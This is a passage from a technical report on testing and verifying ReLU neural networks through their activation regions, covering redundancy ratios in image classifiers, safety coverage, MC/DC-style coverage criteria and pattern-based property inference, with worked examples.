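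Vincent and Schwager apply this idea to a network that steers an aircraft taxiing along a runway, setting the rudder angle from images taken by a camera on the wing. The aircraft's state is two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading error. One network generates a small image from the state, the controller turns the image into a rudder angle, and a third network predicts the state a fifth of a second later. Together they form a single ReLU network with only two inputs. For distances up to 5 metres and heading errors up to 15 degrees, it has 93,298 regions. RPM took 44 hours to list them, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

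Vincent and Schwager used the list to study the aircraft's long-term behaviour. In each region, the next state is an affine function Cx + d of the current state x, so solving Cx + d = x gives any state in which the aircraft would remain. There are three such states, two of them stable. They worked backwards from the stable states for 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing, and found a large set of starting states from which the aircraft is certain to approach one or the other. No finite number of test runs could establish this for every state in the set. However, the proof relies on generated images, so it applies to the real aircraft only as far as those images resemble the ones from its camera.

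Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, use the same approach to study how a classifier responds to changes in a particular image. To darken an image, they subtract an amount β from every pixel and replace negative results with zero, as a ReLU does. They can therefore add this change as a layer before the classifier, giving a combined network whose only input is β. They do the same for covering part of the image with a patch and for moving the image sideways, and they combine several changes by giving each its own parameter. The search moves from region to region in the space of these parameters, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels.

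Munakata and colleagues check whether the predicted label stays the same and also examine the saliency map, a picture of how strongly each pixel affects the score for a class. They examine the map because a network may still label a digit correctly, perhaps by chance, when the image is too dark for people to see the digit. If darkening the image changes the map by more than a set amount, the image fails the test.

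For this test, activation regions have the property that equivalence partitioning requires. A saliency map is computed from the gradient of a score. Within a region, the score is an affine function whose gradient consists of its coefficients, so every image there has the same map. A change in brightness should leave the map unchanged, so the expected and actual maps are both constant across the region, and testing one image gives the result for all of them. This does not hold when the image is shifted sideways, because the expected map shifts with it. The method then has to search each region for the largest and smallest difference between the two maps. The predicted label can also change within a region, as the alarm did in the six-neuron network.

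For small networks, the search can cover every region in the parameter space. For larger ones, Munakata and colleagues follow only the regions along the outermost boundary between changes the network tolerates and changes that make it fail. This is much less work, but the search may miss pockets of failures inside the boundary. Each search also covers only altered versions of one image, so testing a thousand images takes a thousand searches.

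## Image classifiers in which almost every image has a region to itself

If many images shared a region of an image classifier, one check of that region could cover all of them. He, Lei and colleagues (2021) investigated whether images do share regions in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* by running images through trained classifiers and counting the distinct activation patterns.

Their measure is the redundancy ratio. If n images fall into m activation regions, the ratio is

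r = (n − m)/n.

This measure is 0 when every image has its own region, and close to 1 when a large set of images falls into a few regions. In trained image classifiers, it was nearly always close to 0.

### Redundancy in trained networks

He and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks belong to the standard VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet families. The ratio was almost zero in all nine. The MNIST networks contain max pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers, so a shared ReLU pattern doesn't guarantee a shared formula. Recording which number was largest would divide the regions further, which could only lower the ratio.

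To find out what affects the ratio, they trained fully connected networks. For MNIST they used 115 networks with a single hidden layer of 3 to 100 units. The narrowest had a ratio of nearly 1, because three units can produce only eight activation patterns for the 10,000 test images. The ratio fell to almost zero as the layer grew wider. For CIFAR-10 they used 200 networks with five hidden layers of 10 to 200 units each. The narrowest of these had ratios of only about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images. Part of that difference probably arises because the training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Images are more likely to share a region with another image in a larger set, so ratios are comparable only between sets of equal size.

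Longer training also lowered the ratio. On the test set, the ratio fell as the training set grew from 10 to 60,000 MNIST images. The test set stayed the same, so the network must have been dividing the space around its images more finely. Weight decay and other regularisation methods had less influence. The ratio was slightly higher, but still low, when He and colleagues assigned random labels to up to 30 per cent of the training images.

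Even an untrained network had a ratio of almost zero on MNIST. Randomly placed borders separate nearly all the images, so a unique pattern doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

In five-layer networks with 40 units per layer, the first layer alone separated almost all the CIFAR-10 images. Adding the other layers' patterns can only separate the images further, so two images rarely have the same full pattern. However, the later layers individually had higher ratios than the first, so images that differ in the first layer can have the same pattern in the last.

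Random inputs shared regions much more often. When He and colleagues tested single-layer MNIST networks with 40, 50 and 60 units on random inputs, the ratio was above 0.8, or fewer than one region for every five inputs. They conclude that unique patterns are a property of the data the network was trained for. But they describe the random inputs as uniform draws from the unit ball, which puts all of them within a distance of 1 from an all-black image. A digit with 100 fully white pixels is at a distance of 10. The random inputs may therefore share regions partly because they are so close together. Whatever the reason, a tester who used random inputs to estimate redundancy among real images would badly overestimate it.

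### Where the next image will land

A low ratio means that most inputs are alone in their regions. Suppose that s of the m regions contain exactly one input. The other m − s contain at least two each, so

n ≥ s + 2(m − s), which gives s ≥ 2m − n = n(1 − 2r).

At least a fraction 1 − 2r of the inputs are therefore alone in their regions. If r is 0.01 for 10,000 images, the images occupy 9,900 regions and at least 9,800 images are alone. Exactly 9,800 are alone if the other 200 form pairs. He et al. describe r as the proportion of examples that share a pattern with others, but when the 200 images form pairs, that proportion is 2 per cent rather than 1.

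The number of lone inputs, s, can also be used to estimate the probability that the next input will fall in a new region. If that input is drawn independently from the same distribution as the first n, it is as likely to be alone as any of the others, so its chance of being alone equals the expected share of lone inputs among all n + 1. If it is alone, it has landed in a region that none of the others reached. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new region is therefore s/n, which is at least 98 per cent in our example.

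After 10,000 tests, only about 2 per cent of the inputs the network receives in operation would thus fall in tested regions. This figure weights each region by how often inputs fall in it, unlike safety coverage, which is the share of all regions that contain a test.

More tests would raise the figure only slowly. On average, each test adds no more than the one before it, because random draws tend to reach the most likely regions first. Raising the figure from 2 to 50 per cent would therefore take at least 25 times as many tests, or 250,000 in total. It would take about 350,000 if all regions were equally likely, and could take far more if many were very unlikely. The insurer's age form, by contrast, needs three tests, one per class, to cover every future applicant.

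The estimate holds only if the inputs are independent draws from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in operation. Test images satisfy this if developers collect images under operating conditions and set aside a random selection. Training images do not, because training has adjusted the weights, and with them the borders, to those particular images, so a new image is not interchangeable with them. Successive video frames are also unsuitable because they resemble each other. For their fully connected networks, He and colleagues give test-set ratios, but for the convolutional ones they report only that the ratio was almost zero. A tester would therefore first have to measure it on suitable images.

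A random test set still estimates the network's overall failure rate, however many regions the network has. If 100 of 10,000 independently drawn images fail, the failure rate in operation is about 1 per cent, give or take 0.2 percentage points. This result does not show how the network behaves in any particular untested region.

Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, prove a link between a network's slopes in regions that contain training points and its slopes in empty regions. The slope in a region is the length of the network's gradient there. If the parameters change slowly during training, the slope stays bounded over a larger part of the input space. Such a bound limits how much the output can differ between a tested image and an untested one nearby, but it does not show that either output is correct.

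### How close the borders are

Images rarely share a region because each is much closer to a border than to other images. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from an input to the nearest border stays comparable to 1/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For 100 units, this is roughly 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by three of its 255 grey levels moves an image further than that, although the image crosses the border only if the change is in the right direction. Two people's handwritten sevens differ by much more than three grey levels in many pixels.

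Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, calculate an upper bound on the number of regions within a given distance of an image. They bound each unit's sum within that distance, much as a verifier does for a box of inputs, and count the units that could switch on or off. If C units could switch, there are at most 2^C regions.

In the six-neuron network, for example, the sum of unit a is x₂ − x₁, which equals 0.5 at the input (1, 1.5). Moving the input by a distance δ changes this sum by at most 1.41δ. Within a distance of 0.2, the sum changes by at most 0.28, so a cannot switch. No other unit can switch either, so all inputs within that distance lie in one region. Within a distance of 0.4, the sum can change by up to 0.57, so a can switch but the other units still cannot, and these inputs lie in at most two regions.

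Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish zeros from fours in MNIST images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels. They compared 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. The areas around training images tended to have more regions than those around random images. This comparison uses upper bounds on the number of regions, which are exact only where no unit can switch.

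Researchers disagree somewhat about whether training moves the borders towards the images or away from them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the borders tend to move away from training images. He and colleagues suggest that regions near the data shrink while distant ones change little. Their evidence is that the longest segment that fits inside a region in a random direction was typically shorter for MNIST images than for random inputs.

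The results could differ because the studies measured networks at different stages of training. Zhu and colleagues trained for only 20 passes through the data, during which the average distance to the nearest border first grew and then shrank, whereas He and colleagues compared networks after 10 and 500 passes, so they may have seen mainly the later shrinkage. The two measures can also give different results, because every point in a long, thin region is close to a border, but the region may still contain a long segment.

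Small regions also make the exact formula for a single image less useful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) recommend this formula for what-if analysis, in which a developer changes one feature and calculates the new output. But the result is guaranteed to be exact only if the changed input stays in the same region.

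The redundancy ratio counts activation regions, and some of these may belong to the same linear region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) gives bounds for checking this. If no data point lies on a border, the number of linear regions containing data is at least the number of different coefficient matrices and at most the number of different activation patterns. If nearly every image has its own coefficient matrix, merging regions with the same formula will not help the tester.

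Even when almost every image has its own region, the linear formulas in different regions can be similar. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) measures how much a network's function bends along paths through the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, were smoother along these paths, and networks trained on noisier labels were less smooth. A border may therefore separate two regions where the network behaves almost identically, and counting regions gives that border the same weight as any other.

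### How patterns change during training

The redundancy ratio on MNIST was almost zero before training, but He and colleagues found that it fell steadily as training went on, so it must have risen early in training. Zhu and colleagues' bounds on the number of regions around the images fit this pattern, falling for several passes and then rising. Hanin and Rolnick's counts of regions along lines also fell and then rose. Images seem to share regions most often shortly after training begins, when the network is of least interest to a tester.

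Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, studied when activation patterns settle during training. They prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change to the weights leaves an input's activation pattern unchanged. They also trained 18 combinations of network and dataset. After each batch, they recorded how much the weights had changed and what share of units had switched between active and inactive on a fixed set of validation inputs. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, they tracked only the layers that contain ReLUs.

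They scaled both series to a common range and compared the averages. A lower average means most of the change came early. Across all 18 combinations, the average for the weights was 3.85 times the average for the patterns, so the patterns generally settled first. The ratio was 12 for the language model GPT-2 but 2.3 or less for half of the combinations. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the patterns settled later than the weights.

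An image's activation pattern may still be too unstable for testing when few units switch during training. If one unit in 10,000 switches during a training step, ten units switch in a network of 100,000, and a single switch is enough to put the image in a different region. Briefly retraining a finished network may therefore invalidate a list of tested regions even if it preserves nearly all of an image's pattern.

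### Lone images and mistakes

If images that share a region with many others were more likely to be classified correctly, a tester could at least use region size to decide where to look for faults. Huchette and colleagues summarise one line of research as finding that networks often classify inputs from larger regions correctly and inputs from smaller ones incorrectly, but the underlying experiments measure something slightly different.

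Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, first grouped MNIST images by the activation pattern of the last hidden layer only. They split any group with more than one predicted label by the pattern of the layer before, and continued backwards as long as this helped to separate the labels. The size of a group is the number of images in it, not its volume in the input space. Most groups are defined by the patterns of only some layers, so each can cover many activation regions.

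They did this for three networks with five hidden layers and accuracies between 95.8 and 98.3 per cent. The groups averaged three to five images, though the largest had up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their groups, while correctly classified ones were typically in much larger groups. Small groups also contained most of the images that a network had classified correctly during training and then got wrong again.

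Lone images are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for mistakes, but being alone is only weak evidence that an image is misclassified. If the reported accuracies apply to the grouped images, multiplying each network's error rate by its average group size shows that at most about one group in seven can contain a mistake. Since most groups are small, most small groups must be free of mistakes. With full activation patterns, being alone no longer helps a tester find mistakes, because almost every image is alone, whether the network classifies it correctly or not.

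### Distance between patterns

He and colleagues also found that images of the same class have similar patterns. They showed this with K-nearest neighbours (K-NN), which finds the K labelled examples closest to a new one and chooses their most common label. The distance between two images can be the number of units that are active for one and inactive for the other. This comparison uses only the zeros and ones of the patterns, not pixel values or the network's outputs.

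| Network trained on MNIST | K-NN accuracy on the patterns |
|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% |

With wide enough fully connected networks, K-NN exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST but reached only around 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, about the same as the networks themselves. Untrained networks gave poor results even though almost all their patterns were different. Training therefore brings the patterns of similar images closer together without making them identical.

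K-NN labels an image by comparing its activation pattern with those of labelled images in other regions, so it does not give an individual region a meaning. Without those labelled images, the pattern is just a list of zeros and ones. If a region's only image is a seven, a tester cannot tell from that region alone whether the next image to land there should also be a seven.

Two inputs whose patterns are at distance zero can still be classified differently, as in the six-neuron alarm. Between regions, closeness is only a statistical guide. On the MNIST patterns, K-NN was wrong for 5 to 14 images in every thousand, and testers are looking for rare cases like these. When a network mistakes a four for a nine, the pattern may well be close to those of real nines, so K-NN would also label the image a nine.

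The borders also depend on how the network was trained. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that different optimisation techniques produce completely different regions for the same task, even when the networks are about equally accurate. Huchette and colleagues report from this study that batch normalisation, which rescales the sums inside a network, produces regions of uniform size, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, produces more regions around the decision boundaries.

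Some researchers define regions by the network's predictions instead. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) places a grid on a plane through the input space and counts the areas in which the predicted class stays the same. The average count correlates strongly with test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each area can contain many activation regions. Its borders are decision boundaries, so it has a label that a person can understand, though that label is the network's prediction and may be wrong.

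## One test per activation pattern: safety coverage and its weaker substitutes

Path coverage, a measure from ordinary software testing, is the share of a program's execution paths that the tests follow. In a ReLU network, each activation pattern corresponds to one such path. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, carry the measure over to networks under the name safety coverage. For a network N and a set of tests T it is

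M(N, T) = (number of activation regions that contain a test from T) / (number of activation regions).

In the six-neuron alarm, the inputs (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.85) lie in the same strip, so they cover one of the 20 regions, or 5 per cent. The first test passes and the second fails, but adding the second does not increase the coverage.

Sun and his co-authors discuss safety coverage mainly to explain why testers need something weaker. One of their digit classifiers has 784 inputs and 76 units in its first layer. With almost any weights, that layer alone divides the full input space into 2^76 regions, about 8 × 10^22. A million tests would cover at most one region in 7 × 10^16.

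In lecture slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, co-author Huang equates going through every activation pattern with formal verification. This is right if a solver checks each whole region, as with the collision-avoidance networks, but one test per region proves much less.

### Boxes around a single image

Activation regions, which each contain the inputs that share one ReLU pattern, are general polyhedra. Sun and colleagues describe them as hyper-rectangles, meaning boxes with sides parallel to the input axes, but the regions rarely have that shape. A first-layer unit's border is parallel to a side of such a box only if the unit responds to a single input. In the six-neuron network, for example, the strip runs diagonally. The formula for safety coverage still works if we count regions instead of boxes.

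The boxes probably come from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), which Sun and colleagues credit for the criterion. Its method searches for adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after a small change. It starts from one correctly classified image and changes pixel values in steps of a fixed size τ, producing a grid of altered images. If we measure distance by the largest change to any pixel value, each grid image is the centre of a small cube with sides of length τ, and the cubes fill the space around the original.

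Wicker and colleagues prove that testing the grid images is enough if the cubes are so small that whenever the network classifies a cube's centre correctly, it also classifies the rest of the cube correctly. A pass at the centre then holds for the whole cube, which isn't guaranteed for an activation region. The definition of these cubes doesn't involve ReLUs.

To choose τ, Wicker and colleagues use a limit ħ on how fast the network's confidence in a class can change with the input. If a change of class always involves a change in confidence of at least ℓ, a step of τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ is small enough, because no point in a cube is further than τ/2 from the centre. But over all possible inputs ℓ is close to zero, because two images on either side of a decision boundary can be almost identical and receive almost the same confidence. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test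 images, but those contain few such pairs, so the estimate would probably be too high to guarantee anything. Even a coarse grid is enormous. With steps of 0.02 and changes of up to 0.1, each pixel of an MNIST image has 11 possible values, so the grid contains 11^784 images, or about 10^816.

Sun and colleagues also cite this work as showing that full safety coverage is NP-hard. But Wicker and colleagues' complexity result is for a different problem, deciding whether an image has an adversarial example of a given class nearby. They treat the search as a game and show that the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of game states, which they put at roughly 1,000^20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 50,000^100 for the larger ImageNet images. In the version published in 2019, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues drop the term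 NP-hard and say only that full safety coverage is difficult to achieve.

### Fewer things to cover

Software testers rarely attempt full path coverage either. They settle for smaller sets of conditions, and researchers have devised similar ones for neural networks.

The simplest substitute is neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. Huang compares it to statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, and objects that it is too easy to reach 100 per cent. In the six-neuron network, a single test at (2, 2.25) activates all six units. The output is 16 and the alarm sounds, as it should. Neuron coverage is then 100 per cent and safety coverage is 5 per cent, but the test has not revealed the fault.

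DeepGauge, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, has finer criteria for single units. One divides the range of a unit's outputs on the training data into equal sections and requires a test in each. Another requires the unit's output to go outside that range, and a third requires the unit to be among the most active in its layer. None of them measures how one unit affects another.

Sun and colleagues wanted to include such effects, and modeled their approach on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance requires for the most critical software. Suppose a program takes some action if (k > 3 or m = 0) and n ≠ 4. MC/DC requires tests in which each of the three conditions changes the decision on its own. For example, with m = 1 and n = 5, changing k from 4 to 2 changes the decision from yes to no. Four tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight combinations.

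In the network version, a unit in one layer acts as a condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover the pair if they show the required changes. There are four criteria, which differ in what counts as a change:

| Criterion | Earlier unit | Later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches, and no other unit in its layer does | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes in value, and no unit in its layer switches | Switches |
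| Sign-value | Switches, and no other unit in its layer does | Changes in value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes in value, and no unit in its layer switches | Changes in value without switching |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. Sun and colleagues also allow groups of units, called features, in place of single units.

The number of pairs grows only with the products of neighbouring layers' widths. The six-neuron network has eight pairs, and the digit classifier with 76 units in its first layer has 23,602, counting pairs from that layer to the ten outputs.

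Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if incomplete coverage by the first always implies incomplete coverage by the second. In this sense neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, which they call weaker than safety coverage. The second claim does not hold when a unit is active for every possible input, because no two tests can then cover its pairs, and sign-sign coverage stays below 100 per cent even with a test in every region. Value-value coverage also requires value changes that safety coverage does not test for, since these can occur between two tests in the same region.

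### One pair of units worked through

Sun and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a network that has two inputs and two layers of three units:

r = max(0, 4x₁ + x₂)

s = max(0, −2x₂)

t = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

u = max(0, 2r − 7s + t)

v = max(0, 3r + 6s − 5t)

w = max(0, −r + 4s + 9t)

For two of their test inputs, the sums inside the units are:

| Input | r | s | t | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
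| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |

Between the first input and the second, unit r switches off, s and t keep their states, u switches off, and w switches on. The two tests therefore give sign-sign coverage of the pairs (r, u) and (r, w).

This depends on Sun and colleagues counting a unit as active when its sum is exactly zero, as the sum of s is at (0.1, 0). Under the definition used so far in this report, s would be inactive there and would also switch, so the tests would not cover the pair. Moving the first input to (0.1, −0.01) avoids the problem because s then has a sum of 0.02.

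A more serious weakness is that r does not cause the change in u. If r alone fell from 0.4 to 0, the sum of u would fall from 0.8 to 0, and u would still count as active. The sum reaches −14 because s rises from 0 to 2. Sign-sign coverage keeps the states of the other units fixed but lets their outputs vary. This cannot happen in MC/DC, where a condition is either true or false, so fixing its state also fixes its value. Sun and colleagues' claim that such a pair shows one unit independently affecting another is therefore too strong, even for their own example.

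### Finding the next test with a linear program

Random inputs rarely produce such specific combinations of changes, so Sun and colleagues start from an existing test and use linear programming to look for a second one. They take the first test's activation pattern and reverse the states of the two units in question. With the pattern fixed, the conditions for covering the pair are linear inequalities, and the solver finds the input closest to the first test that satisfies them.

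For the pair (r, u) and the starting test (0.1, 0), the program is to minimise δ subject to

−δ ≤ x₁ − 0.1 ≤ δ and −δ ≤ x₂ ≤ δ

4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 (r switches off)

−2x₂ ≥ 0 (s stays active)

x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 (t stays inactive)

14x₂ ≤ 0 (u switches off).

The last line follows from the others. With r and t at zero, the sum of u is −7s, which equals 14x₂. The smallest δ is 0.08, at the point (0.02, −0.08). The sum of r is exactly zero there, so the new test has to lie slightly beyond that point. The new test is still more than ten times closer to the starting test than (0, −1) is.

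The program leaves v and w free, so it fixes only a partial activation pattern. In a deeper network it also leaves out every layer after the later unit's layer. For the digit classifier with 76 units in its first layer, the programs have between 862 and 1,164 variables. Sun and colleagues report that each took less than a second on a laptop.

They also write that the method returns a pair of tests whenever one exists. This can only be true for a given starting image, because the linear program keeps the earlier layers in that image's activation pattern. If the program has no solution, a different starting image may still yield a pair. For networks too large for linear programs, they use a gradient-based search, which has no such guarantee.

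The same technique works for neuron coverage. In Huang's description, the tester looks for an inactive unit that is close to switching on, such as one with a sum of −1 rather than −100. The program then keeps the pattern of the earlier layers, requires this unit to be active, and again minimises the distance. On MNIST this reached about 98 per cent neuron coverage, against 81 to 83 per cent for DeepXplore.

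### The oracle and the digit classifiers

Generated images come without labels, and Sun and colleagues consider it too expensive to have people label them all. Instead, they use an oracle that passes a new input if it is close to a correctly labelled image and the network gives both the same label. If the two are close but the network gives them different labels, they count the pair as adversarial. The tester chooses the distance that counts as close.

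This oracle assumes that the right answer does not change within the chosen distance, so it does not need the regions. It detects labels that change when they should not. It cannot be used to check an unusual handwritten seven that is far from every labelled image, and a digit classifier may make many of its mistakes on such images.

Sun and colleagues tested ten fully connected networks with three to five hidden layers, all at least 97 per cent accurate on MNIST. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the ten.

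| Criterion | Coverage | Share of test pairs that were adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Sun and colleagues required the later unit's sum to grow by a factor of at least two for the sign-value criterion and at least five for the value-value criterion. They set no minimum for the change in the earlier unit's value.

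The coverage figures show that the criteria are achievable, unlike safety coverage. The adversarial pairs are weaker evidence that the criteria help to find faults. The solver looked for the nearest input that switched certain units, and a search for nearby inputs across so many borders might find adversarial examples whichever units it switched. Separating the two effects would require comparing these tests with equally close ones generated without the criteria.

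A later experiment in the 2019 version illustrates how networks with similar coverage can differ in how easily they are fooled. Sun and colleagues compared a convolutional network of 14,208 hidden units with a simpler one of 1,536. For one pair of feature maps (the sets of units that share a filter), sign-sign coverage was 99.7 per cent in the larger network and 100 per cent in the smaller. The share of adversarial pairs was 1.6 per cent in the larger network and 7.6 per cent in the smaller, which was also easier to fool with a standard attack method.

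### Does coverage predict faults?

Sun and colleagues argue that coverage should mainly measure how much of a network's intended function the tests exercise, rather than help find adversarial examples. To check whether it does, they measured coverage on all the MNIST test images of the digit 0, then on those of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage exceeded 90 per cent with zeros alone, so the other nine digits could add less than 10 percentage points. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose roughly linearly with the number of digits.

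This is good evidence against neuron coverage, but weaker evidence for sign-sign coverage. Each new digit also added about a thousand images, and more images form more pairs, so coverage would probably have risen even if the extra images had all shown the digit 0. The experiment should have compared sets of equal size. It also measured how varied the tests were, rather than how well they found mistakes.

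In a 2019 study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues found that coverage and robustness are only weakly related. One can fairly defend coverage as a measure of the tests rather than the network, since a thorough set of tests may well reveal a fragile network. But anyone who accepts this defense can no longer treat high coverage as itself a sign of safety.

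In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC). They argued that sorting a unit's outputs into categories such as active and inactive discards most of the information in them, so NLC uses the outputs themselves. For each layer, it computes the variances and covariances of the units' outputs across all the tests and averages their absolute values. It then adds up these averages over the layers, so tests that produce widely spread outputs score highly.

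*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) questions whether NLC is a coverage measure at all. Suppose two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues therefore ignore any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the score stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order reduced NLC by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

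Safety coverage avoids these defects. It never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order and cannot exceed 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues point out that measures based on discrete categories avoid such problems by design. But for a large network, safety coverage stays close to zero, so it does not provide a useful point at which to stop testing either.

When Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with its rivals, they assumed that a good measure should score adversarial images higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues also criticize this assumption, arguing that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a large set of passing routine tests. Likewise, an adversarial set can reveal many faults while leaving most normal inputs untested.

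Yuan and colleagues also assumed that 10,000 real images should score higher than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues doubt this too, because noisy copies that look alike to people may produce very different activity in the network. This effect is extreme for activation regions. In a network of 100 units, the nearest region border is typically about 0.01 away from an image, while noise of up to 0.1 per pixel moves a 784-pixel image by more than 1. Nearly every copy would therefore land in a new region, and the noisy set would have about ten times the safety coverage of the real one. But a tester who wants to know whether the network can read different people's handwriting would learn far more from the real images.

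According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues respond to the objection about when to stop testing by saying that coverage of neural networks is not comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should try to make NLC as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful for guiding test generation, and they consider the experiment on that use properly designed. Sun and colleagues' criteria have a similar use, since each uncovered pair gives the solver a definite target. Whether the resulting test reveals a fault depends on the oracle.

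## Grouping activation patterns into classes with a meaning

Safety coverage treats every combination of unit states as a separate class. A partial activation pattern fixes the states of only some units, so it can cover many activation regions. In the six-neuron alarm, when unit e is inactive, the output is f = max(0, 3c + d − 4). Since c and d never exceed 4, f never exceeds 12, and the alarm sounds only above 12. Fixing e as inactive therefore covers 12 of the 20 regions, and the network's answer is "no alarm" in all of them.

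The network gives the same answer for every input in this class, which it may not do within a single activation region, but that answer is sometimes wrong. The network keeps the alarm silent at (0, 1.3), which is correct because x₂ − x₁ is 1.3, so the test passes. It also keeps the alarm silent at (3.5, 3.5), where the difference is 0 and the alarm should sound, so that test fails.

### Learning a pattern and proving it

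In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) find partial activation patterns automatically and use the verifier Reluplex to prove that every input matching a pattern gets the same prediction. One of their methods starts from the full pattern of a single input. It drops the constraints on one layer at a time, beginning with the last, until the proof fails. It then restores the constraints on the layer that caused the failure and tries to drop them one unit at a time.

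Suppose we start in the alarm network from the input (0, 1.3), which activates every unit except b and e. We can't free both e and f, because (1, 1.5) has the same states in the first two layers and sets off the alarm. We can free f alone, but the pattern still covers only one region, because f is always active when the other five units have these states. The method keeps all the units that feed into a fixed unit, so its classes are convex polyhedra, which suit linear programming but are often small.

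The method also needs the network to make the same prediction throughout the starting region. Otherwise, it can only cut off the part of the region with the wrong prediction. Dingliwal and colleagues found a way to free units in regions with mixed predictions too, which made up 53 of the 127 regions in their diabetes network. Let D(x) be the affine formula that gives the predicted class's lead over the other class within the region. They free units as long as the network's actual lead stays above D(x) − ε, for some chosen ε, then keep only the inputs where D(x) is at least ε, so the actual lead is positive at all of them. With ε set to half the starting input's lead, the new classes contained more training examples than those from Gopinath and colleagues' method for 50 of the 127 starting inputs, and equally many for 41.

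Gopinath and colleagues' other method learns patterns in one layer and leaves all earlier units unconstrained. They run many inputs through the network, record which units of the layer are active, and train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. For the last layer of the alarm network, the tree could first test whether e is active. If it is not, the answer is "no alarm". If e is active and f is not, the answer is again "no alarm". If both are active, the alarm sounds for some inputs and not for others, so the method discards that pattern.

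The verifier then checks the surviving candidates. If it finds an exception, Gopinath and colleagues also fix every unit that has the same state for all known inputs with the pattern. If the verifier still finds an exception, they fix every unit in the layer to its state for one of these inputs. If that fails, they drop the candidate.

They tried this on one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 inputs. A pattern in the fifth layer matched more than 109,000 of them, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The proof took under five minutes, but only after they had fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. They also proved 3,600 narrower patterns that fix units in earlier layers as well. Each of these proofs took about a minute.

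The fifth-layer pattern made some safety requirements easier to prove. To show that every input in a given range gets the advisory "clear of conflict", the verifier can prove that every input in the range matches the pattern, and that every input matching the pattern gets this advisory. For one requirement, this took seven minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. For another, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The pattern matched only 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs in that requirement's range, so Gopinath and colleagues had to check the rest of the range separately. These checks ran in parallel, and the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

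A list of unit states means little to an aviation expert, so Gopinath and colleagues translated some patterns into ranges of the five inputs. They found, for example, that the advisory is "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly behind at a certain distance and heading, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts could compare this statement with what they knew of collisions, and they confirmed that it was valid and had not been known before.

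For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues used a network with ten layers of ten units. Half of the 22 patterns derived from single images covered fewer than 20 training images each. Six patterns that fix units in only one layer each covered between 3,075 and 5,333 training images. The images covered by a single-image pattern look alike, while those covered by a one-layer pattern show the same digit in different handwriting.

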